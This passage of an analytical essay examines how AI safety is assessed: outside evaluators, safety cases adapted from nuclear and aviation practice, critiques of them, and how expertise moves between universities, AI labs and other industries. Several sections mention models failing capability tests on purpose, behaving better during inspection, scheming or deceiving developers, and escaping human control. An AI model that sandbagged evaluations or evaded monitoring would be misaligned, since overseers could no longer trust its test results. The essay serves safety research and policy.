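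The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and making developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people. If it worked, liability would bring AI closer to the conditions behind the aligned-interests defence in aviation, where a disaster visibly costs the manufacturer money. It would do less about harms that are slow to appear or hard to trace to one model.

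| Assessors | Access | Independence | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation designees | Work on the aircraft every day | The manufacturer pays them; since 2020 the law has given them more protection | Usually 15 to 20 years |
| METR at Anthropic | Extensive internal data and interviews, which the company could limit | No payment, but close social ties, and the company controlled redactions | Specialists in a field only a few years old |
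| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share | The government pays them, though some have worked for developers | A mixture of former company researchers and others |
| Evaluators under the draft SAFE AI Act | A place inside the company | The government would send them | Would depend on whom it could recruit |

Government evaluators would have the legal backing that METR lacks, but being placed inside the company would not by itself give them a designee's experience. The FAA's specialists also had a legal mandate, yet they knew far less about MCAS than Boeing's engineers did. Evaluators would need to work with the company's researchers long enough to learn what the researchers worry about, and they would need enough protection to report it.

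They would also need standards to check against. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An aviation designee starts from extensive written standards, though applying them takes judgement. Cotra concludes that the field must publish its evidence to develop such standards, so heavy redaction does harm even when the evaluators who saw the evidence judged it well.

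The gap in experience will close slowly. Nobody has spent 15 years assessing frontier models, and developers may replace a model before anyone has learned much from how it behaved in use. Evaluators can still find out whose judgement deserves trust. The Glasgow physicists came to believe their Russian colleague partly because he correctly predicted what each small change to the apparatus would do. The forecasts that Anthropic showed METR could serve the same purpose if evaluators recorded who made each one and compared it with the model that followed. That would test how well the company's researchers understand what they are building, though someone who can forecast benchmark scores may still be bad at judging how dangerous a model is.

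## What changed when safety cases moved into AI research

Evaluators who gain access to an AI company still need a way to decide whether what they have seen shows that a system is safe. AI safety researchers had no settled method for this, so in 2024 they began borrowing the safety case from older industries. Safety engineers have since complained that the AI version leaves out much of what made the original useful.

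The differences could have several causes. AI researchers may have lacked judgement that safety engineers pick up at work and never write down. They may have overlooked something the engineers did write down. Or they may have changed the method on purpose, because AI models are unlike reactors and aircraft. Researchers can correct an oversight by reading more, but to gain tacit knowledge they would have to work with safety engineers. A deliberate change may need no correction.

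### From reactors to AI models

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. *Regulatory reform*, an article by the risk consultancy Risktec, traces the concept to that year's Nuclear Installations Act. Other industries mostly followed after accidents. Chemical plants came under similar rules after disasters at Flixborough in England in 1974 and Seveso in Italy in 1976, and offshore platforms did so after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment in 1996.

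*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) connects this spread with a change in British regulation. Regulators used to prescribe technical requirements, and a manufacturer showed it had met them. Increasingly, they set goals instead and left the manufacturer to argue that it had achieved them, which gave it more room to use new technology. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, thought a safety case should primarily assure the company running the platform and secondarily satisfy the regulator.

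Sujan and colleagues reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries and warned that companies and regulators without experience of them can end up with documents that are too complicated, lack focus and exist mainly to satisfy the rules. They wanted more evidence that safety cases work, and suggested that hospitals use them to set out risks rather than to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable.

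Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, cited this review when they proposed safety cases for advanced AI in March 2024. They described four arguments that a developer could make, using the example of a robber and a diamond:

- Inability: the robber is a baby who cannot walk, so he could not steal the diamond even if nobody guarded it.
- Control: he could steal it if he were free, but he is in jail.
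- Trustworthiness: he could steal it but reliably obeys the law.
- Deference: the owner takes the word of a trusted security manager that the diamond is safe, as people might one day rely on a credible AI adviser.

They expected developers to move down this list as models improved, because an inability argument fails once a model becomes capable enough.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, published that October, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) also pointed to the use of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation, but noted that it was largely unclear what a safety case for frontier AI would look like. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme the same year, and its staff helped to write templates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mentioned safety cases in their safety policies. The move from an early AI paper to company policy took about a year, compared with three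 decades for the move from nuclear power to defence procurement.

### Safe to release or safe by design

The most detailed criticism comes from the University of York, where researchers have worked on safety cases since the 1990s. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use the term "alignment safety cases" for those that AI safety researchers have developed for frontier AI since 2024. They point out that both Clymer and Buhl justified using safety cases for AI by saying that other industries use them. If the AI version drops the techniques those industries rely on, the industries' experience no longer supports it.

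That reasoning is sound, but the older industries' record was never strong evidence. Habli himself asked for proof of effectiveness in the 2016 review he co-wrote. AI researchers also have a reason to write safety cases that doesn't depend on history. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) that spelling out the reasoning behind a release shows people exactly where they disagree.

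Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that alignment safety cases start too late. These cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas engineers in older industries begin a safety case when they begin the design and update it until the system is retired. The York researchers argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". For an AI model, those decisions might include filtering information about weapons out of the training data, or rejecting a design that would hide the model's reasoning.

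The AI papers cover the period after release but mostly leave out the period before it. Clymer and colleagues wanted auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still held and to withdraw approval if it did not. Clymer's group and Goemans's group both state that they focus on deployment and that developers could also use safety cases for decisions about training. Because they chose this focus deliberately, neither lost tacit knowledge nor ignorance of the literature explains the omission well.

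Starting the safety case with the finished model may still have been a poor choice, because a model's history can help an assessor interpret its tests. Suppose the model that failed all 100 break-in attempts was trained on many descriptions of similar tests. Its assessor would then have more reason to suspect that it recognised this test and held back, but she may never learn about the training data if the safety case starts with the finished model. Design decisions do reveal less about an AI model than about an aircraft. An engineer can calculate how a thicker fan blade will change the stress on it, but a developer can't calculate how a change in training data will change everything a model does.

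Later work by Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute does discuss development. The York researchers object that it proposes a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, even though the stages affect each other. They also read it as implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems, and suggest the reverse. The Challenger accident supports them, since the shuttle was a complex system and NASA's habits mattered a great deal.

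### A missing argument, rebuilt

The York researchers also found a claim in the template by Goemans and colleagues that has evidence attached but no argument connecting the two. The template sets out how a developer could argue that a model does not add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks. It separates conventional attacks, which developers can test for, from novel ones that do not resemble anything known. The claim is that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, and the evidence listed is that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack and has both a procedure for revising the safety case if one appears and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

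This is more than a mistake in drawing the diagram. The evidence shows that the developer has prepared to respond to an attack, but the claim is that the model creates no risk of one. A nearby fire station does not show that a house cannot burn. The evidence could at most support a weaker claim, that the harm from novel attacks will stay within acceptable limits. Even this holds only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to withdraw the model < time until the harm becomes unacceptable.

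Suppose that monitoring staff need 48 hours to notice an attack, managers need 12 to decide what to do, and engineers need two to take the model offline. The response takes 62 hours. If an attack can do unacceptable damage within a day, the claim is false, even though the developer has all three procedures and follows them perfectly. A proper argument therefore has to support each part of the inequality:

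| What has to be true | Evidence that would support it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice a new kind of attack quickly | Detection times from surprise exercises in which testers try unfamiliar attacks | Attackers may run a copy of the model that nobody monitors |
| Managers agree quickly to withdraw the model | Timed drills, and a named person with authority to act | Withdrawing the model loses money |
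| Withdrawing the model stops the harm | Tests of the shutdown procedure, and proof that the developer controls every copy | The attack may be able to continue without the model |
| Unacceptable harm takes longer than the whole response | Records of past attacks, and worst-case estimates by security experts | A novel attack may be faster than any past one |
| The developer does not restore access until it has dealt with the new risk | The revision procedure, and records of people following it | Customers may press for an early return |

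Goemans and colleagues had already noted that harm could happen too fast for the people monitoring for it to keep up, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. They left both of these weaknesses to be solved in a full safety case. In the rebuilt version, either one could make the whole argument fail.

The missing step looks like a slip in a part of the template that interested Goemans and colleagues less than the part on conventional attacks. They probably knew the literature, since they define arguments correctly, use them almost everywhere else, and say that a claim must be specific enough for evidence to support it directly. They also draw on Robin Bloomfield's work for their types of argument and thank him for his feedback. Anyone could catch the slip by applying the paper's rule about specific claims, though an experienced reviewer might have caught it by instinct.

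The fourth row of the table is different because there is no rule for estimating the speed of an attack that nobody has imagined. An expert in older safety cases could point out that an estimate was missing, but would probably need a security specialist to judge whether a given estimate was any good.

### Fixed rules and risk cases

Clymer and colleagues recommended turning guidelines for safety cases into "hard standards", meaning clear-cut requirements. Their example from aviation is a rule that a navigation system must locate the aircraft to within ten nautical miles with a specified reliability. They were inconsistent about how far to go, writing "where appropriate" in one place and "to the greatest extent possible" in another. The York researchers see the recommendation as a misunderstanding, because regulators introduced safety cases to allow flexible arguments in place of rigid rules.

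In practice, regulators often combine goals with detailed requirements, according to Wilkinson, a risk consultant who reviewed an academic critique of safety cases. Lord Cullen recommended this combination after Piper Alpha, and Britain adopted his recommendation. Feakins and colleagues also call for industry standards for frontier AI, like those that carmakers follow. Clymer's proposal is therefore closer to normal practice than they suggest when they criticize it.

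A better reason for caution is that a rule about AI could become obsolete within one generation of models, whereas aviation had decades to learn which rules work. For example, a rule that approves any model that fails in 100 attempts to break into a system stops making sense once a model can fail on purpose. Clymer and colleagues wanted each standard to state the safety argument behind it, which would help people see when to drop the standard. A regulator who inherited only the number of attempts might keep enforcing it.

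The dispute over "risk cases" is partly about the name. Clymer and colleagues worried that a developer's safety case would leave out important dangers and that evaluators would not notice. They proposed that outside experts write an opposing risk case, putting the AI system "on trial". Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence had reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. They add that the International AI Safety Report, an influential review of the science, has since repeated Clymer and colleagues' recommendation.

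Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases". The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* records that the ministry refused because a new name would cause confusion. But it agreed in principle to his idea of a single, concise case maintained throughout an aircraft's life. For aircraft, it also accepted his definition of a risk case as reasonable confirmation that the operator is keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable. In a statement, *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave welcomed the acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. It is misleading to say that the ministry rejected the idea, although some of its agreement may have been only on paper, since the auditors did not examine in detail whether the documents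 had become shorter.

The ministry was judging a different kind of risk case from the one Clymer and colleagues propose. Haddon-Cave's was a safety case with a better name and a sharper focus, and the armed forces or their regulator would have written it. The risk case in Clymer and colleagues' proposal is a separate document, written by the side opposing the safety case. They cite Haddon-Cave and report that he wanted to change safety cases into risk cases, so they adapted his idea on purpose, but keeping the name is confusing.

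They also have support within safety engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, recommend "counter-cases" that argue against the main claim. Both men have long experience with aircraft and other critical systems and were among the first to propose structured safety cases.

### Where the system ends

Bloomfield and Rushby's own criticism of AI assurance goes deeper than terminology. They divide the development of a critical system, such as an autopilot, into eight steps:

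1. Describe the environment the system will work in.
2. State what the system must do.
3. Look for hazards.
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Assemble the whole argument into an assurance case, a broader term for a safety case.

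According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification in step 7. The failures occurred in step 5, often because engineers had made a mistake in an earlier step. In the 737 MAX, for example, they had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. If AI follows the same pattern, the worst mistakes will not occur in the testing of finished models, which now takes up much of developers' effort.

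Bloomfield and Rushby also think AI researchers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. The FAA certifies software only as part of a particular aircraft, because the same program can be harmless in one place and deadly in another. For an AI model, the wider system includes the people who use it, some of them in ways nobody planned, and the computers that deliver it. They mention the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, in which a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world. An AI company could cause similar damage by releasing a bad update, even if the model had passed every test. Small faults can also become intolerable when millions of people encounter them.

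They found that company and government safety frameworks hardly discussed these matters. The frameworks relied on weak methods such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and the usual remedy was to adjust the model. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to add a guard, which is a separate component that checks what the main system does. The guard is simpler than the main system, so engineers can verify it more thoroughly.

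Their other main concern is that AI assurance lacks theories that lead "from something measured to something useful". In ordinary software, if a demanding set of tests finds no errors, an established theory of testing lets the tester conclude that the program contains no unreachable code. In the break-in example, no accepted theory lets assessors conclude from 100 failures on a practice network that criminals could not use the model against a real company. For now, assessors have to rely on judgement. Engineers from older industries could teach them to notice that a theory is missing, but cannot supply it because they don't have one either.

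### Why the old methods may not fit

Bloomfield and Rushby concede much to researchers who want new methods. A general-purpose model may end up in almost any product, which makes steps 1 to 5 difficult, and nobody fully understands how a trained model works, which makes steps 6 and 7 difficult. The final step, assembling the case, depends on the other seven. They propose carrying out the full process for a range of representative uses. This would reveal many hazards, but it could not show that it had found them all.

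Goemans and colleagues think that the older literature provides only a foundation and may not transfer well to frontier AI. They describe the difficulty of showing that any analysis is complete as perhaps the core challenge, because the models are opaque and can take so many different actions. Deliberate opposition makes this harder, since a capable model, unlike a corroding pipe, might behave better during an inspection, and human attackers look for whatever the safety case missed. Safety engineers have also found opposition difficult to handle, and Feakins and colleagues cite earlier work that found practical problems in extending safety cases to security.

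These are good reasons to change parts of the method, but they do not justify all the differences. An intelligent adversary makes it more important to connect evidence to claims, since the adversary will exploit any gap between them. If tests of the finished model are less trustworthy, evidence from its development becomes more valuable.

### Arguing for safety

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that AI companies should focus on safety cases. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that writing one will lead a researcher to look for reasons to think the model is safe. This would matter less if companies stopped whenever the argument failed, but he expects them to go ahead anyway and to press researchers to make the company look good. He would prefer a risk report, reviewed by outside experts, that collects the evidence on both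 sides, including incidents and employees' opinions.

Greenblatt considers the objection that this gives up too much, because a developer should have to show that its model is safe. A report that finds "no compelling evidence" of danger could leave AI safety researchers to prove that a model is unsafe, much as the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had to prove that it was unsafe. He agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but he expects that in practice they would write bad safety cases, and that pointing out the flaws would not be enough to stop them.

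Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's criticism applies to alignment safety cases and not to the original method, which collects evidence about risk throughout development. This answers only part of the criticism, because Haddon-Cave and others had found that experienced industries also produce "paper safety", documentation that confirms a decision already made and does not influence the system. Better technique would not remove a company's motive to produce it. Bloomfield and Rushby take the problem more seriously, naming complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance. They require safety-case authors to record every doubt about an argument and then either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

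Calling the document a risk report instead of a safety case may not change much, as a reader commented under Greenblatt's article. Greenblatt had expected some pressure to play down concerns whatever the format. Anthropic now publishes risk reports, and METR's review of the August 2026 report found that the public wording about research speed was less informative than it could have been. This suggests that having outside reviewers with access to the full version matters more than the format.

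### Was any tacit knowledge lost?

Deliberate adaptation best explains most of the differences that Feakins and colleagues describe. Their clearest example of someone misreading the literature comes from outside the main group of safety-case papers. In 2025 Dillon Bowen and colleagues wrote that, under a British defence standard from 1997, testing could stop once a developer had one compelling safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence's published documents require safety work until equipment goes out of service. They suspect that Bowen's group may have formed its impression from alignment safety cases. If so, later readers mistook a choice openly stated by the first AI researchers to write about safety cases for a fact about safety cases in general.

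The two groups have begun to work together. Bloomfield co-wrote *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), which finds that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model alone, to use in their own arguments about a product. Developers do not currently provide one. Such a case would help with the boundary problem, since the developer knows the model and the customer knows where it will be used. But Bloomfield has written about AI assurance for more than 35 years, so his involvement is weak evidence that safety engineers in general are joining in.

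Habli and colleagues at York proposed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument in 2025. It places the new dangers of frontier models within a broader safety case for the whole system and its setting. Feakins and colleagues also sketch their own safety case, covering models that deceive their developers and models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. It draws evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards. However, the sketch mostly cites existing AI research and leaves several parts for others to fill in. Experienced safety engineers can evidently improve the structure of the argument, but they still depend on AI researchers for much of its content.

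None of this rules out a loss of tacit knowledge. The loss could be causing AI researchers to miss problems, which would be hard to detect from published papers. A direct test would give the same flawed safety cases to experienced safety engineers, to AI researchers, and to AI researchers who had spent a month with the textbooks. If the month of reading closed most of the gap, the missing knowledge was already in print. If the engineers still found serious flaws that the others missed, and struggled to explain how, AI researchers would have good reason to work beside them. The organisers would also need to check that the flaws mattered, because an engineer trained on aircraft may see a problem in something that is harmless in an AI model.

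## How people carry knowledge between universities, labs and other industries

If AI researchers need to work beside experienced safety engineers, some people will have to change jobs. People who change jobs already bring a great deal of knowledge into AI companies, but the best-documented moves are from universities, not from aviation or nuclear power.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States by linking their publications to government employment records. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The share of academics leaving each year rose from 2.2% at the start of the 2010s to 3.4% in the early 2020s, and about 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

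The study counts every employer except universities and colleges as industry, so its figures don't distinguish a researcher who joined a non-profit to evaluate AI models from one who joined Google. The data also stop in 2021, before the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT.

More recent figures, however, show a shift towards academia in first jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that, among new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went into industry, academia or government, the share going into industry fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. The number going into industry hardly changed, from 280 to 288, while the number staying in academia rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a "brain drain". It does for new graduates, but the figures cover only first jobs, so they don't show whether supervisors are staying in academia or whether the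 graduates who stayed will still be there in five years.

### What a university group loses

Professors are a small part of the flow of people from universities to AI companies. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) cites a rough count by The Atlantic of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. But a professor who supervises six doctoral students at a time, for five years each, trains about 24 researchers in two decades. If she left for a company, colleagues would take on some of those students and she might train junior staff there, so the loss would be smaller than 24 and hard to estimate.

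Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes an ideal cycle in which academics go into industry, learn what they could not have learned on campus, and return to teach it. But he expects most colleagues who take leave to join AI companies to stay there, according to a Chinese report by 张, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Gonzalez admits that he would find it very hard to give up a company's resources and return to graduate students with little equipment. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, one of the professors who left in 2026, had supervised a student who developed a well-regarded open model. When Koyejo joined Meta, it was unclear whether any teaching would continue.

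If the cycle breaks, students may learn about the most advanced models from people who have only read about them. Those students would be like the laboratories that tried to learn how to build a laser from a middleman, though Collins heard of only two such cases.

Pay is part of the reason people leave universities for industry. Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, compared with $392,000 for the top 1% in universities. Computing power may matter as much to safety researchers. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, said she needed the data, computing power and budget that safety research on frontier models requires.

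Company staff also see new models first. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Frazier and Bharat Chandar note that OpenAI's researchers use models months ahead of any the public has. Academics can read about such a model's odd behaviour when the company publishes a report, but by then its staff have had months to get used to it. However, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that some company employees have little more access than academics do. University groups can also do serious work on open models. They are at the greatest disadvantage when they study the newest systems, for which there is the least evidence about danger.

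Fewer people are bringing experience to the United States from abroad, too. The number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI.

### What moved when people changed labs

In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, set up less than a year earlier to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, moved to Anthropic, and as he left he criticised OpenAI for favouring "shiny products" over safety (Fortune, 2025).

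Leike continued his research agenda when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. He said that his new team would work on weak-to-strong generalisation, among other things. In this kind of experiment, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and see whether it outperforms the weaker one. The experiment is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising a system that is cleverer than they are. The OpenAI team had already published the method, so Anthropic could have taken it up without hiring anyone. Leike could add a sense of which results to trust and which variations had failed, but the public record of his move does not show how much of this he passed on.

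OpenAI no longer had a separate group with its own leaders and its own claim on the company's computing power, though Leike said the group had struggled to get enough of it. Other members moved to other teams at OpenAI and kept their individual skills. Leike presumably had to rebuild his transactional knowledge at Anthropic, since knowing whom to persuade at OpenAI was of little use there.

That October, OpenAI closed another team, its AGI Readiness group, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. The group's head, Miles Brundage, left partly because he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important while working there. His departure may have helped outsiders, because someone who knew how a frontier company made decisions became freer to write about it.

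The practice of evaluating models for dangerous abilities is easier to trace from one organisation to the next. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit where METR began as a project before becoming independent. Several of METR's researchers came from frontier AI companies. When Transformer's article appeared, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. People who had worked together therefore helped to establish evaluation in a non-profit and then in government, and METR's staff later took it inside Anthropic. METR also publishes a good deal about its methods, so the documents and the people followed much the same path, and the path alone does not show how much depended on personal contact.

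Safety researchers can also bring their experience back to a company without returning to safety work. Lilian Weng led safety teams at OpenAI until 2024 and then co-founded a rival, Thinking Machines Lab. In the summer of 2026 she announced that she was leaving it. Days later she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Her job would be to make the technology advance faster, so a count of researchers' moves might wrongly record her return as a gain for OpenAI's safety expertise, though it could be one if she notices hazards that her new colleagues would miss.

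Teams can break up even when most of their members stay at the company. 爱范儿 reports that Google DeepMind has reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the paper on AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, and that nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors have left Google. A Google vice-president replied that the science teams had widened their work without changing direction. DeepMind also pulled back from some of its safety research on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The researchers still have the skill, but those who no longer practise it will find it harder to teach, as the weapons designers did after 1992.

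Some technology companies now hire a start-up's leading staff without buying the start-up, a practice that Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* calls a "reverse-acquihire". A group that moves together keeps its habits of working together, so this probably transfers more tacit knowledge than hiring the same people one by one. The start-up may keep its documents and computers but have nobody left who knows which of its results are reliable.

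### Engineers from older industries

There are no comparable figures for people who move into AI safety from aviation, nuclear power or similar industries, and the evidence is mostly personal testimony. In 2026, a systems safety engineer who had written safety cases and attended police-led investigations of failure sites described talks with certain AI organisations. The engineer reported always meeting "serious scepticism" about whether systems safety applied to the organisations' work, and a preference for techniques from computer science.

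The engineer gave an example of the skill these organisations might be turning away. People who specify the behaviour of drones and delivery robots learn to ask how a machine could follow an instruction in the narrowest or most inconvenient way. Over many arguments, they discover that a constraint they thought obvious is missing from the specification. AI researchers call the same problem specification gaming. Someone who has spent years finding such gaps might be good at finding them in an AI agent's instructions, even without knowing how to train one.

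This is one person's account, and it does not name the organisations or give their reasons. Some of the scepticism may have been justified, since even Bloomfield and Rushby concede that several of their usual steps are hard to apply to general-purpose models. The engineer also criticised safety professionals, saying that many assume their methods will transfer unchanged or refuse to see AI as a serious risk. The engineer's impression that AI safety makes hardly any meaningful use of these methods is too strong, given the work on safety cases since 2024.

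A public health specialist with more than twenty years' experience, mostly in government, made a related complaint. Several people told this applicant that former government employees were a poor fit for AI because they were "too rigid and rule-bound". The applicant answered that public health workers constantly make decisions with too little information. These comments were about former government employees, so they are only indirect evidence of how AI organisations see safety engineers. If AI organisations do see safety engineers as rigid, that is odd, because British regulators turned to safety cases partly to get away from rigid rules.

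Similar barriers came up in interviews with 18 other experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people who led organisations or worked on recruitment. Representatives of three organisations said they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions that tested familiarity with the community, for example by checking which events a candidate had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary. One senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

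These applicants came mainly from technology, law, policy and management. Many had volunteered after reading an article about hiring problems, so they were more likely than most to have had a bad experience. Employers also had reasons to be cautious. One received 670 applications for a single post, and another found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly when they tried the work.

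A vocabulary test measures a useful ability, since an assessor who cannot talk to AI researchers will learn little from them. But a newcomer would expect to pick up interactional expertise in AI on the job, whereas a good engineer's sense of when evidence is too weak may have taken fifteen years to develop. In an earlier round of interviews, several people thought a senior manager could learn enough about AI safety in weeks. A reader who had run a small AI safety organisation doubted this was possible without a lot of individual mentoring. That doubt is even more reasonable for a safety engineer, who would need to understand how models are trained and tested as well as how people in the field talk.

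An employer could judge applicants better by giving them a real evaluation report and asking what it fails to establish. An engineer with years of experience in aviation might spot a missing argument even if she had to look up half the terms. If she spotted nothing, that experience would be a weaker reason to hire her.

### Limits on talking and publishing

People who do get inside a lab may not be able to pass on what they learn there. Google DeepMind reportedly enforces agreements that keep some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months. Developers replace models so quickly that much of what a researcher knows about a particular model could be out of date before she starts her next job. Her more general habits, such as checking whether a model has had enough time on a test, would still be useful.

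Review before publication affects which projects researchers choose. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. Most of the comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. The employee said that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. Unlike redactions in a report, experiments that were never run are invisible to readers outside the company.

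AI companies have better reasons for some of their secrecy than the laser laboratories had. But a former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If that is typical, newcomers get a misleading sense of what insiders worry about from the published record.

The field's publishing habits are another barrier. Many AI safety researchers post their findings on LessWrong, an online forum, or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, even professional alignment researchers must first earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They told him that they already worked with everyone they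 wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them.

Posting on a forum makes sense for an individual AI safety researcher, since a post can get detailed comments in a day, while even a fast conference takes about three months. The forums are also free to read, unlike many engineering journals. But an engineer in the nuclear industry is unlikely to come across them, and researchers who talk mainly to people they know may not find out what others have already done. Specialists in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

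### What publication records miss

One way to measure such separation is to count who writes papers with whom. Suppose a field contains 900 AI researchers and 100 safety engineers. If co-authors paired up at random, the share of pairs with one person from each group would be about

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

If only 2% of the pairs are mixed, the groups work together about one-ninth as often as chance would predict. Researchers can make the same comparison with citations by counting how often each group's papers cite the other's.

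*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) tracks how individual authors move between topics. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when an author's mix of topics stays the same and grows as the mix changes. Most of the main movements between fields were into AI. For example, the net flow into AI from computer networks and communications was 213. These fields are too broad to show whether people are reaching safety teams in particular.

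All these methods can only track people who publish. In the data of Akcigit and colleagues, industry employed 68% of AI researchers but produced only 32% of AI papers, so the average industry researcher accounted for less than a quarter as many papers as the average academic. The study also compared people who left universities for industry with similar people who moved from one university to another. Three years later, those who had gone into industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year relative to those who had moved between universities. They therefore become harder to see on a map of co-authors just as they begin to carry knowledge into industry.

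Researchers whose work is more visible may also be more likely to leave academia for industry. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by two to six percentage points over the next one to three years.

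Job records avoid this problem but have others. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) tracks moves between firms using people's online career histories. It classifies each job as AI-related or not by searching for AI terms, and classifies each move by the job the person left. An engineer who went from certifying aircraft to assessing models at an AI company would count as a non-AI move, even though such a move could bring safety-engineering knowledge into AI.

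Even a complete record of jobs and papers would show only who had the chance to learn from whom, not whether they did. Goemans and colleagues, for example, had feedback from Bloomfield, but their template still had a gap. People can also learn from each other without leaving any trace in the literature. A citation search found only one of the seven British laser laboratories Collins studied, and he learned who had taught whom by asking. A researcher could do the same in AI safety by asking evaluators whom they contacted the last time a result looked wrong, and whether that person had ever worked in another industry.

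### Concentrating experts or spreading them out

There is a good case for having many safety researchers in a few companies. They can examine unreleased models, including their internal workings, and sit near the people who train those models. Colleagues can copy one researcher's useful habit the same week, and it may soon reach rivals because frontier companies hire from the same small pool. Companies can also attract people who might otherwise never have worked on safety. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that in July 2026, minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division.

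These gains leave others worse off. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that researchers' moves to top firms reduce the number of published papers by about 1,000 a year in AI and 2,000 in the rest of computer science. These figures overstate the loss if the researchers do more useful work in private, and those who leave for industry do file many more patents. But neither papers nor patents measure the skill that students would have picked up from these researchers.

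The choice of research questions may also suffer. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that work with no obvious commercial value will always struggle to get support inside a company, and that industry's dominance is already affecting what safety researchers investigate. Universities are best suited to slow or speculative projects, but they are less useful for this work if the people who know most about current models have left.

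A small community can also share a blind spot. A paper quoted in Transformer warns that research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, could repeat the mistakes of scientists who convinced themselves fifty years ago that apes were learning language. The paper points out that most of the studies come from a small, overlapping group of researchers, many of whom already expected AI to be dangerous. They may be right about scheming, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, as it was among weapons designers who had all learned from the same codes.

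In older industries, some safety expertise sits outside the manufacturers. Airlines, air traffic control services and maintenance companies have to run their own safety-management systems, because the way people use and repair a safe aircraft can make it dangerous. In 2011, American regulators told banks to have their financial models checked by people who understood them well enough to provide "effective challenge", even when an outside supplier had built the models. By analogy, a hospital that uses an AI model to sort patients needs somebody who can tell when the model is failing there, because its developer may never see those patients.

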